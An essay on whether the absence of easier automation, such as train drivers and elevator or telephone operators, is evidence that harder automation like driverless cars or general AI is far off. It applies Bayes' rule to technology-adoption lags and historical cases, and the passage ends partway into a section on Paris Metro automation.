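# The track record of arguing that harder automation is far off because easier automation has not happened

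## The argument and how it can be tested

People who forecast automation often reason from the jobs that machines have not yet taken. Driving a train looks much easier than driving a car across a city, because a train runs on rails along a fixed route, under signals that control when it may move. Most trains still have a driver, so many people conclude that driverless cars must be a long way off. People also apply this reasoning to general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They argue that engineers who cannot replace a taxi driver are unlikely to replace a lawyer or a physicist soon.

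The argument from missing automation is that machines are far from doing a harder task because they do not yet do an easier one. A mechanical engineer writing in Torque News, a car site, used a version about railways to doubt a $1,500 autopilot for a family car. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, expected the troubles of driverless cars to recur in automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots.

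Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. People still do the easier task.
2. They still do it because no machine can.
3. The harder task needs at least the abilities that the easier one needs.

If all of that holds, no machine can do the harder task either. The conclusion that automating it is far off also depends on an assumption people seldom state, that the missing ability will be slow to arrive.

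The premise that easier automation has not happened is the easiest part of the argument to check, and it is sometimes wrong. When the transit consultant Jarrett Walker took up the subject in 2016, in Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?*, most trains had drivers, but fully automated rail transit had been in regular service for more than 30 years and many trains ran without them. Walker also argues briefly that software able to drive a car anywhere could presumably run a busy transit line. Such a line follows a set path, involves a narrow range of situations and needs no map of everywhere, and its owner can narrow the situations further with exclusive lanes or rails.

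It is much less certain how driving and general AI rank in difficulty. According to Moravec's paradox, perception and movement, which are easy for people, are often harder for machines than reasoning that people find hard. Most people would rank drafting a contract as harder than turning left across traffic, but an engineer trying to automate both might find the reverse. In that case, the absence of automated drivers would be only weak evidence about when legal work could be automated.

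That leaves the move from "nobody has automated it" to "nobody can", and most of the trouble lies there.

### Why a person may still have the job

Suppose a town is considering a robot to mow its park. Automating the job is technically feasible if the robot can cut the grass to the town's standard in real conditions, including slopes, wet leaves and objects left on the grass, even if nobody buys one. It is cost-effective if the robot costs less than the wages and other expenses it saves, which is more likely in a large park than on a traffic island. It is permitted if law, safety rules and labor agreements allow it. A bylaw against unattended blades in public places would rule out the robot at any price, and so would a contract that reserves mowing for the groundskeepers. Automation is adopted when the robot regularly mows the park in place of a person.

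A visitor who sees a groundskeeper behind a mower can tell that the town has not automated its mowing, but not which of the other conditions failed. Possibly none did, and the town has not made the change yet. Economists call the time between a technology first working and its wide use the adoption lag, which can be long even when no single obstacle explains it.

### Ability and adoption are different forecasts

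People often confuse the argument from missing automation with the argument that whatever kept a person in the easier job will also keep one in the harder job. The computer scientist Jesse Dunietz made the second argument in the science magazine Undark (2018). According to Dunietz, most train cabs still have people in them mainly for social and economic reasons, including liability, union contracts and a proposed federal rule requiring two people in most locomotives, and the same pressures could keep cars and trucks from ever driving entirely without human help. This is a forecast about adoption, so it could be right even if engineers build a car that drives itself perfectly well.

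The Torque News column does not separate technical difficulty from trust. Lane markings that shift from day to day with construction are a technical difficulty, but whether passengers feel comfortable with software in the cab of a commuter train is a matter of trust and provides very little information about the software.

Dunietz's argument depends on whether the obstacles to driverless trains also apply to driverless road vehicles. Liability probably does, since removing the driver from any vehicle leaves the company to take the blame for a crash. Labor contracts don't, since a railroad's agreement with its engineers does not bind a taxi company. Cost can even favor automating taxis before trains. A British railway engineer whom Dunietz interviewed spoke of trains with 1,300 or 1,700 people aboard. The driver's wage is small when divided among that many passengers, but a person alone in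 a taxi pays for the whole driver. Dunietz recognized this, observing that driverless vehicles were making inroads in taxis, local shuttles and long-distance trucking, where the savings were greatest.

### What an unused machine is evidence of

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how far the sight of a human driver should move anyone. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% probability means odds of 1. The rule multiplies the odds held beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the hypothesis is that the technology is infeasible, the rival is that it is feasible, and the evidence is that it sits unused:

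odds(infeasible, given unused) = odds(infeasible) × P(unused if infeasible) ÷ P(unused if feasible)

A technology that cannot do the job almost always goes unused, so the probability of that is approximately 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore approximately 1 divided by the probability that a feasible technology goes unused. The exact ratio is slightly lower because companies occasionally adopt machines that fail.

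Suppose someone thinks a technology is 50% likely to be infeasible and believes that feasible technologies go unused 80% of the time. If the technology is unused, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The odds of infeasibility rise from 1 to 1.25, and the probability rises only from 50% to 56%. If feasible technologies go unused only 10% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 91%. From a starting probability of 20%, the same two ratios give 24% and 71%.

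The likelihood ratio is never below 1, so a missing machine is always at least slight evidence that nobody can build it, except in the limiting case where the ratio is exactly 1 and it is no evidence. It is therefore reasonable to treat a missing machine as evidence, but people go wrong when they assume the ratio is very large without checking how often working machines go unused.

### How long working machines stand idle

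Economists have measured a quantity close to the one the formula requires. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A 2008 draft of the paper put the average at 47 years and the median at 35.

Comin and Hobijn estimated the arrival dates rather than looking them up. Use of a technology typically climbs steeply after it arrives and then flattens, so the curve for a country where it arrived recently is still steep when the curve for an early adopter is nearly flat. They fitted the general shape of the curve to American data and inferred each country's arrival date from the bend in its own curve. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent, this gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States,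 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, World Intellectual Property Organization, 2026) gives a newer estimate, an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. The spread matters more here than the average. A tenth of the lags were 7 years or shorter, half were 36 or shorter, and nine tenths were 81 or shorter. These percentiles give the share of cases in which a technology that already worked somewhere had not yet reached a given country at a given age. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to that share, starting from 50%.

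| Years since invention | Share of cases still without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of infeasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 36 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 81 | 10% | 10 | 91% |

By these numbers, a technology's absence is almost no evidence that it doesn't work when the technology is young, but strong evidence when it is very old. That seems about right as a rule of thumb, though the figures have flaws that bias them in different directions.

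Some of the table's faults make the argument from missing automation look stronger than it is. Comin and Hobijn measured the lag until a technology first arrives in a country, but wide use comes later. A country can have its first computers while nearly every office still works on paper. Their data also cover only major technologies that eventually spread in rich and poor countries alike, which leaves out machines that worked but never caught on. Accounting for either the later spread or the missing machines would raise the share of feasible technologies that sit unused at any given age.

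Newer technologies, however, have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies invented ten years later about four years faster, and that this trend held throughout the two centuries. Fink and colleagues report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Even 15 looks high beside their own averages of 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 for 4G. For the internet, nine tenths of the lags were 9 years or shorter. If new kinds of automation spread like the internet, their absence after ten years would already be significant evidence. But they may spread differently, because automation can require workers to give up jobs or regulators to allow vehicles without drivers, and a mobile network requires neither. Rich countries, which account for most of the famous cases of missing automation, also usually adopt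 early anyway. The estimates are rough too, because only 57% of the country-technology pairs that Fink and colleagues examined gave results they considered plausible and precise.

Cost studies are a second way to estimate the same number, and they look more closely at particular jobs. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied which tasks would be profitable to automate with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Those tasks account for about 23 percent of the wages paid for vision work, according to *Rethinking AI's impact*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that took part in the study. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, then used a model in which a company can automate part of a task. Their paper, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, identified 420 tasks across 263 occupations that computer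 vision could in principle take on. It used a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to estimate how accurate each task has to be, then compared the cost of reaching that accuracy with the wages automation would save. For a company acting alone, automation was worth the cost for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks.

Measured by wages, cost alone would leave between 77 and 89 percent of this work with people. Putting those shares into Bayes' rule raises a 50% prior to 56% or 53%, close to the first worked example. The shares are calculated from what would save money, not from what companies did. The 11 percent worth automating also rises sharply if one supplier builds a system and spreads its cost over every company that needs it. The share of feasible automation that goes unused can therefore fall quickly once someone sells it as a service, even if the technology does not improve.

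Li and colleagues also explain why a person so often stays on the task. Improving a system's accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it nears perfection, and past some point removing the remaining errors costs more than employing a worker to catch them. The company then buys a system that does part of the job and keeps someone for the rest. Most of the savings in their model come from this kind of partial automation. A person can therefore still be working on a task when a machine does a large part of it.

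### Finding the reason in a particular case

Averages are only a starting point, because the reason for a particular delay is often on record and affects how strong the evidence is. A train under a crew rule, meaning a law, regulation or contract clause that fixes the minimum number of people operating a vehicle, will have a driver whether or not software could drive it. The probability that a feasible system sits unused is then 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the driver's presence is no evidence about whether the software is feasible. At the other extreme is a machine that would be cheap and legal, that customers want, and that rival companies would race to install. If nobody has one after decades, the most likely explanation is that nobody can make it work.

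Apart from cost, three recurring causes of delay in transport don't depend on what the machine can do. The first is weak competition. A city's metro has no rival that could run driverless trains through the same tunnels and charge less, and its operator may answer to politicians who care more about service than about savings. The second is social resistance. Employees who expect to lose their jobs strike or lobby, as the Teamsters union has done against local permits for driverless vehicles, and managers may accept a slow schedule to avoid conflict. The third is legal barriers, which often grow out of that resistance. The US Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 required cities that wanted federal transit money to protect their existing employees against a worsening of their positions, which removes much of the saving from a driverless train for as long as those employees stay. Regulators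 may also demand a far better safety record from a machine than from the person it would replace.

Elevators, telephone exchanges, metros, freight trains, airliners, cars and trucks, radiology and office work with language models are all cases where an outsider can look up the reason for the delay, or most of it. The same questions apply to each:

- When did the automation first work? A demonstration on a closed track does not settle this. The date that matters is the first regular service, in real conditions, to the standard the job requires.
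- When did it spread, if it did?
- What stood in the way in between: technical limits, cost, permission, or the distrust of the people who would have to ride in it or rely on it?
- What would someone relying on the argument from missing automation have forecast during the gap, knowing only what people knew then?
- What happened, both to the easier task and to the harder one?

Testing the argument also requires a definition of "automated". Ashley Nunes, a researcher at MIT, told Dunietz in 2018 that his group had yet to find a safety-critical system without people overseeing it in real time. If "automated" meant that nobody was watching, hardly anything in transport would have qualified. It is more useful to count a job as automated when a machine has replaced the person on the spot, and to record separately how many people remain in the control room.

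These are famous cases, not a random sample. People remember machines that worked for decades while a person still did the job, because that is odd. They do not write histories of the many years when a machine did not exist because nobody could build it. In 1960 no machine could take dictation, and anyone who concluded from this that machines were decades away from interpreting between two spoken languages was right. A fair sample would include many such correct predictions. The well-known cases illustrate how the argument goes wrong and what the warning signs look like, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

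## Elevator and telephone operators

The economist James Bessen checked which of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had since been eliminated by automation. According to the news site Quartz, which covered his working paper, he found only one, the elevator operator. Boardinghouse keepers also disappeared, but for lack of customers, and telegraph operators disappeared because the telegraph became obsolete. Most automation is partial, so anyone who looks only for occupations that disappeared will miss almost all the automation since 1950.

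Counting the people in a job can mislead just as badly, as Census Bureau figures for two kinds of operator show.

| Year | Elevator operators | Telephone operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 41,000 | 190,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 | 249,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 | 214,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 | 375,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 | 372,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 | 420,000 |

By 1950, some Americans had been riding push-button elevators for about half a century and dialing their own calls for more than thirty years. Yet that year's census counted more elevator operators and more telephone operators than any before it. Someone arguing then that harder automation was far off because easier automation had not happened could have pointed to the nearly half a million people still doing these two jobs.

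### What an elevator operator did

On an early electric elevator, the operator started the car, chose its direction, controlled how fast it sped up and slowed down, and judged when to cut the power so that it stopped level with the floor. The operator also opened and closed the doors, decided which calls to answer, and passed waiting people when the car was full. In a department store, the operator called out the goods sold on each floor.

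People learned to operate elevators quickly. When New York's operators went on strike in 1920, a spokesman for the building owners claimed that a replacement could learn the job in several hours. That was probably optimistic, since newspapers reported that several people died in accidents in cars without trained operators. Even so, engineers needed more than sixty years, from the first push-button patents of the 1880s to 1950, to build a machine that could do the job in a busy building.

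Engineers automated the elevator operator's job in pieces. In 1925 three engineers at Otis, the largest American elevator company, described the progress in a patent application, which the historian Lee Gray quotes in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Machinery first controlled how quickly the car sped up and slowed down, then brought it exactly level with the landing, and by 1925 also determined how far from the floor to begin stopping. An operator with all this equipment had much less to do than one in 1900, but the census counted each as one elevator operator.

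### Push buttons in small buildings

In 1886 the Boston engineer John H. Clark filed a patent for an elevator that passengers could run themselves. It had two buttons, one for up and one for down, which the rider had to hold until the car arrived. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., improved on this with a button for each floor, call buttons on the landings and a mechanism that stopped the car automatically. From the 1890s into the following decade, manufacturers developed such elevators for private houses and then for small apartment buildings.

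Elevators like Coyle's suited only small buildings. According to Elevator World, a switch under the floor sensed the passenger's weight and disabled the buttons on every landing, so nobody outside could call an occupied car away. This protected the rider but limited the car to one person or group at a time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if a trip for one group takes a minute and groups average one and a half people, the car carries 90 people an hour. An operator who collects twelve people on a three-minute round trip carries 240. The difference would matter little in a family home, but an office building with Coyle's elevators would need nearly three times as many shafts as one with operators to get everyone upstairs in the morning.

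Doors were another problem. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer who designed push-button controls for private residences in the 1890s, wanted a notice on each landing reading "The machine will not work unless all landing-doors are closed." Anyone who got out and left a door open stopped the elevator for everyone else, so Mailloux added an alarm that a waiting passenger could sound on the floor where the car had stopped. This might work in one household, but not in a building used by hundreds of strangers.

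### Why busy buildings took longer

The Otis engineers who wrote that summary, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, tackled heavy traffic in a series of patent applications in 1925. Two of their systems kept an operator in the car but gave them fewer duties. The application of May 21 described a bank of elevators with no operators. A car would stop for everyone going its way, and only one car would answer each call. When traffic was light, one car would answer most of the calls, and others would join it as calls increased. At least one car would keep running until the system had answered every call, and the cars would then return to assigned floors.

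This took over the operator's decisions about where to go, but passengers still had to open the doors by hand and close the car door behind them. Machines could already move the doors, as in the system Otis had filed in February, where the operator opened and closed them with a lever. Elevators still seem to have lacked a door that could close safely with nobody watching for a passenger's arm.

In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Otis engineer Stephen Nichols (2018) dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. People had already been riding in elevators without operators for decades, so the 1950 date makes sense only for the modern kind, which has automatic doors and can serve a large commercial building.

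Even then, engineers were still finding things that operators had done without anyone thinking of them as skills. An operator with a full car ignored further calls. Automatic cars could do this by weight, but Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee who filed two elevator patents in 1953, complained that passengers' weights varied too much and that the weighing mechanisms were hard to keep accurate. He proposed a floor of spring-mounted panels that would register how much of the floor people were standing on. Operators had also kept people from pushing in while others were getting out. Lerch designed a sign above the door that flashed "OUT" to do this, and a 12-story building in San Antonio installed one.

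Some people in the industry doubted that this would work in office buildings. *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, another of Gray's articles for Elevator World, describes a patent application that Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, filed in May 1950. Shirley wrote that operatorless elevators were useful in some places but impractical in office buildings with heavy traffic. He proposed instead putting a television camera in each car and having operators run the elevators from a console on the ground floor. In December 1952 a Philadelphia newspaper reported that operators there expected to keep their jobs for many years.

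Shirley's view was wrong by 1950 but would have been fair in 1920, when no system could coordinate a bank of cars and no door could close safely by itself. The use of operators in skyscrapers was then good evidence that machines couldn't do the job. The years from 1925 to 1948 are harder to judge. Otis had a design for directing the cars but no suitable door. It might have developed one sooner if customers had been eager, but the Depression and the war nearly stopped the construction of tall office buildings, so few new towers needed elevators.

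### Were people afraid of automatic elevators?

In the popular account, driverless elevators spread slowly because passengers disliked them. Henn dates the driverless elevator to 1900 in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a report for the American public radio network NPR, and says that people hated it and took more than fifty years to become comfortable with it. Gray, whom Henn interviewed, described passengers who walked in, saw no operator and walked straight back out.

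Fear can't explain most of those fifty years. The push-button elevator of 1900 could carry only one group at a time, so it was unusable in an office tower even if the tenants were willing to ride it. Meanwhile, people in private houses and small apartment buildings were riding without an operator. They may have been more willing because they knew the building and the other riders, but their example shows that the public did not simply refuse to push the buttons.

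There is better evidence of fear from the 1950s, when automatic elevators could handle office traffic. In the summer of 1954, Westinghouse put a recorded voice in one of the ten automatic elevators at the National Distillers Building in New York. The voice told passengers to press a button or let go of the door. Otis introduced a rival system a year later. Both were meant to reassure people who were used to an operator. *Talking Elevators*, Gray's article for Elevator World, quotes a *New Yorker* piece on why they were needed. The magazine reported that manufacturers had perfected self-service, but the public "remains leery". Most elevators going into large new buildings could run themselves, yet owners planned to keep operators in them until tenants were ready to push the buttons.

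A visitor to one of those buildings would have seen a person operating an elevator that didn't need an operator. As with a train under a crew rule, the operator's presence had a likelihood ratio of 1, so the visitor could learn something about the tenants from it but nothing about what the elevator could do.

This hesitation seems to have lasted years rather than decades. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 by November 1963, according to a union president in Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a news item from that month. The number fell by about 70 percent in 13 years, in a city with thousands of old elevators to replace.

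Some of the fears in 1963 were about personal safety rather than the machinery. Some young women would not enter an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people had boarded, because they felt safer in a crowd. Operators had also provided a kind of security, which some newer buildings replaced with television cameras in the elevators and a doorman watching the screens in the lobby.

### Did the 1945 strike cause the change?

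In September 1945 about 15,000 building workers in New York went on strike, leaving elevators without operators. Henn reports that the strike kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes, and that building owners then demanded a change. The tax figure looks high, because another account puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day, or about half of Henn's total over a strike of roughly a week.

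The timing fits Henn's explanation, since automatic doors arrived three years after the strike and the Dallas elevators two years after that. A strike also gives an owner a reason to automate beyond saving on wages, because an automatic elevator keeps running when the staff walk out.

But New York's operators had walked out before, 17,000 of them in 1920, and no wave of automation followed. Owners then had no automatic elevator that could handle an office building's traffic. The strike also doesn't explain why the first modern installation was in Dallas, or why New York still had 35,000 operators five years later. Henn cites no order or sales figures connecting the strike to the conversions. The strike most likely made owners more eager for a machine that Otis had been developing for more than twenty years. Telephone companies offer better data on whether labor disputes speed up automation,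 and the effect there was small at most.

### What the Empire State Building expected to save

By 1963 an owner could work out the value of automation directly. The Empire State Building employed 100 operators to run 74 elevators. It planned to start installing automatic elevators that December and to have 58 of them running by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, or about $34,500 per elevator. Management expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators:

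$2,000,000 ÷ 5 years ÷ 65 operators ≈ $6,150 per operator per year

The calculation leaves out interest and maintenance. If the building had borrowed the money at 5 percent, each dismissal would have had to save about $7,100 a year to repay the loan in the same time. The $6,150 presumably includes benefits and other costs as well as wages.

The payback time depended heavily on wages. In 1934 New York's operators threatened to strike for $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, about $3,000 in 1963 money. If replacing each operator had saved that much and the equipment had the same real price, the conversion would have taken about ten years to pay for itself. Rising wages can therefore make automation worthwhile even if the machines don't improve.

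The building still did not get automatic elevators until 13 years after Dallas, probably because it opened in 1931 and already had elevators that worked. A developer putting up a new tower had to buy elevators anyway and paid only the extra cost of automatic ones, while the owner of an old tower had to throw out working equipment. Replacing old machines takes time even when everyone agrees that the new ones are better, which helps explain why there were still 37,000 elevator operators in the 1970 census.

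### Automatic telephone exchanges

Early telephone calls went through a switchboard, where an operator connected two lines by plugging in a wire. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889 and patented it in 1891. According to a story that may not be true, the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was redirecting Strowger's calls. In later versions, each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the two lines were connected.

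Strowger offered the invention to the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that came to run most American telephones. Bell did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Bell's managers thought human operators gave a flexible, attentive service that no machine could match, and they saw dialing as pushing work onto customers.

A few small independent telephone companies bought automatic switchboards, mostly for rural exchanges where paying someone to sit at a switchboard all night made no sense. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last Bell exchange to change was on Santa Catalina Island, off California, on June 4, 1978, almost 90 years after the automatic switchboard was invented.

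AT&T took a long time to automate its telephone operators' work, even though it seemed an ideal company to do so quickly. By the early 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half its workforce. It had plenty of capital and manufactured its own equipment. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to investigate the delay.

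AT&T was slow to automate its exchanges partly because the early machines weren't good enough. It tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it neither saved much money nor improved on manual service. The company tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907, but machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities and predicted that it would cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80 percent.

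AT&T was judging its own reluctance to automate, and its managers liked human operators. But independent companies were free to install Strowger's system, and only a handful did so in its first 25 years. That makes it more believable that the early machines offered little advantage in most places.

The 30 years between the invention of automatic switching and AT&T's first automatic exchange, in Norfolk, are shorter than Comin and Hobijn's average adoption lag. Most of AT&T's delay came afterward, as it converted the rest of its exchanges.

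### Why a working machine was not enough

Connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who had the wrong number or an emergency. A company that replaced them had to find other ways to do this work, rewire the exchange, sometimes in a new building, and hire people to maintain the machines. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and someone had to teach them to dial. Regulators had to approve rate changes.

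Even telephone numbers had to change for automatic service. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they could not dial a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. Without this simple change, automatic service in large cities might have been impossible.

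Preparing an exchange usually took two to three years, while the switch from manual to dial took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a simple model. A company has n activities, such as billing and customer service. Each has a task of its own and also depends on one shared task, which at AT&T was connecting calls. The cost of activity i for each unit the company produces is

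g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·[γ₀ = γᵢ]

The term γ₀ is 1 if the company has automated the shared task and 0 if it hasn't, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating both tasks saves α, and automating one saves half of that. The bracket equals 1 when the two tasks use the same kind of technology and 0 when they don't, so β is the company's gain when they match. Each automated task also has a fixed cost, θ.

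If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, each activity costs 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 when everything is manual. Automating only the shared task saves 0.15 but loses the 0.2 benefit of matching, so the cost rises to 0.85. Automating everything lowers the cost to 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.50, but the company has to pay θ for n + 1 tasks instead of one.

Whenever β is more than half of α, replacing only the operators raises running costs, so the company would refuse the machine even if it were free. It has to change everything together or wait. The model assumes that matching is valuable, so it can't prove that the need to change everything together delayed AT&T. The evidence for that is the long list of other changes in the company's own records.

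### Why small towns waited longest

The cost of manual switching grew quickly with the size of a city. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. In a large city a call might pass through several operators, who had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the switchboard. AT&T feared that it would eventually need most of the suitable young women in American cities as operators.

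In small towns, a few operators could run an exchange cheaply. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked cities by their 1910 population and found that 98 percent of the 50 largest had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79 percent for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest. Much of the country lived in places where dialing saved little, and 43.5 percent of Americans were still rural in 1940. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its operators finally stopped working the switchboard.

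Automatic elevators spread in the opposite direction, from small buildings to large ones, because early models could not manage heavy traffic. In telephone service, heavy traffic made human operators expensive, so large cities had the most to gain from automation. In both cases, the lack of automation in some places did not show what the best machines could do elsewhere.

AT&T's lack of competition may also explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators often let AT&T raise its rates to pay for new equipment, which would have encouraged investment. They add that other countries took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's dates were 1912 and 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so these comparisons don't show what would have happened under competition. The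 slow uptake among American independents is better evidence that competition would not have sped up adoption, though these companies mostly served small markets.

### What happened when a city switched

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how dial service affected workers. The two economists searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city changed over. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had dial service by 1940. They compared the same cities before and after the change, and against cities that had not changed, to separate the effect of dialing from national trends such as the Depression.

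The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. If the machines had still been unreliable, companies would probably have kept more operators while they fixed the faults. The size of the drop suggests that, the year before, operators had been doing work that machines could already do.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 telephone operators for ten years by matching census records with family trees from a genealogy website. Operators whose cities had switched to dial were less likely to be working, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying ones. But employment among the young women who came after them did not fall. They found work as typists, secretaries and restaurant staff instead.

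The data also bear on whether strikes lead to automation. Cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, after allowing for city size and other differences. An earlier strike had no clear effect. Population explained nearly ten times as much as any other factor. Telephone companies and office landlords are different businesses, but these results are a reason to doubt that the one-week strike in 1945 caused most of the automation of elevators.

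### What people would have predicted

Lawrence and Lowell are similar manufacturing towns in Massachusetts, ten miles apart. Lawrence changed to dial telephones in December 1924, and Lowell in March 1939. For more than 14 years, a Lowell resident who judged the technology by the local exchange would have concluded that machines couldn't connect telephone calls, while people in Lawrence were dialing their own.

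In 1940 most Bell telephones were already on dial, while the elevators in busy office buildings still had operators, even though moving a box up and down a shaft seems far easier than picking one connection out of a billion. Ranking the two tasks by how hard they look would not have helped predict this. Anyone who argued from those elevators that automatic telephone exchanges must be far off would have been wrong, because the exchanges were already in service.

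People who reasoned from machines that already worked made the opposite mistake and expected automation too soon. Congressional hearings around 1940 included warnings that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. That took another 38 years. The number of telephone operators almost doubled, from 214,000 in 1940 to 420,000 in 1970. The census count includes people who ran private switchboards for hotels, hospitals and large companies, and local dialing did not replace them. The telephone companies also needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and the network kept growing.

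## Metro trains

Some metro lines have run with no staff on their trains since 1981, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). At the end of 2023, these lines made up 2,279 km of the world's 20,453 km of metro, or 11 percent. Trains on the rest carried at least one member of staff, though on some of them that person no longer drove.

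Metros should be among the easiest railways to automate because their trains have the tracks to themselves, unlike freight trains on open track.

### Grades of Automation

Railway engineers use a scale called the Grade of Automation (GoA) to describe how much of the work a machine does. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* distinguishes the grades by who or what does each of four jobs.

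| Grade | Starts the train | Stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Machine | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Machine | Machine | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Under GoA2, software drives the train between stations while a person in the cab closes the doors and takes over if something goes wrong. Under GoA3, nobody sits in a cab, but an attendant travels on the train, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. GoA4 trains run with no staff on board, and UITP counts only these as fully automated.

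Passengers see a person in the cab under both GoA1 and GoA2, so they cannot tell from the driver's presence how much of the driving is automated. Likewise, the census counted elevator operators but did not measure how much of their work was automated.

### What a train with no staff needs

GoA4 includes software that drives the train and equipment that does the staff's other work. The trade magazine Rail Engineer described what RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, required before it would let trains run without staff on board.

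The train has to stop at exactly the right place every time so that its doors line up with the glass doors along the platform. Nobody in a cab is watching the track, so something else must keep people off it. UITP reported in 2018 that platform doors do this at 77 percent of stations on automated lines. The others mostly rely on sensors that detect a person or object on the track.

Most automated lines keep trains apart with communications-based train control, in which trains and trackside computers continuously exchange data by radio and the computers work out how far each train may safely go. This equipment covered 72 percent of the total length of automated lines in 2018.

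A camera in every car sends pictures to a control room. If a passenger sets off an alarm, the controller automatically gets the picture from that car and can speak to the people in it. The train carries on to the next station unless it has already stopped, because it is much easier to help someone at a platform than in a tunnel. The cars have no walls between them, so passengers can walk from one end of the train to the other. Staff also need to quickly reach any train that breaks down between stations, so RATP placed mobile teams every four or five stations when it converted its first line.

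Even a GoA4 line still has plenty of employees, but they work in control rooms and stations.

### How far automated metros have spread

In 2000, nineteen years after the first GoA4 line opened, thirteen cities had GoA4 lines, totaling 205 km. By 2023 the total length was eleven times as great, and 60 of the 202 cities with a metro had at least one automated line. According to UITP's yearly figures, the total grew by about 1,000 km between 2020 and 2023, nearly a third of all the metro length added in those years.

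The total therefore does not show the large difference between old and new track. It does provide a rough figure for Bayes' rule. Forty-two years after the first GoA4 line, 89 percent of metro length did not use the technology. If someone in 2023 had been 50 percent sure that trains could not run without staff, seeing staff on a randomly chosen stretch of metro should have raised that to only 53 percent.

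In 2016 UITP forecast 2,200 km of automated metro lines by 2025, as International Railway Journal reported, and the total passed that figure two years early. In 2018 UITP counted 1,026 km and expected the total to triple to roughly 3,000 km by 2023, which was about 700 km too high.

A change of definition explains a small part of the shortfall. UITP now counts a line as a metro only if its trains have at least two cars, a rule the 2018 report did not use, and its newer series gives 953 km for 2018 instead of 1,026. The 2018 report forecast another 2,000 km within five years, but about 1,330 km opened under the newer definition.

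Most of the shortfall was in China, where UITP expected over 1,200 km of automated lines by 2023. China had about a third of the world total that year, or roughly 730 km. UITP based the forecast on confirmed projects, so it could be too high if projects were delayed or lines opened with staff on board. The 2016 forecast was probably too low because many of the Chinese projects had not yet been announced.

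### Paris: an old line converted while it ran

Paris opened Line 14 in 1998 with no staff on its trains, and by 2002 RATP's engineers were proposing to convert an existing line. They chose Line 1, which dates from 1900 and was the most crowded on the network, with about 750,000 passengers a day.

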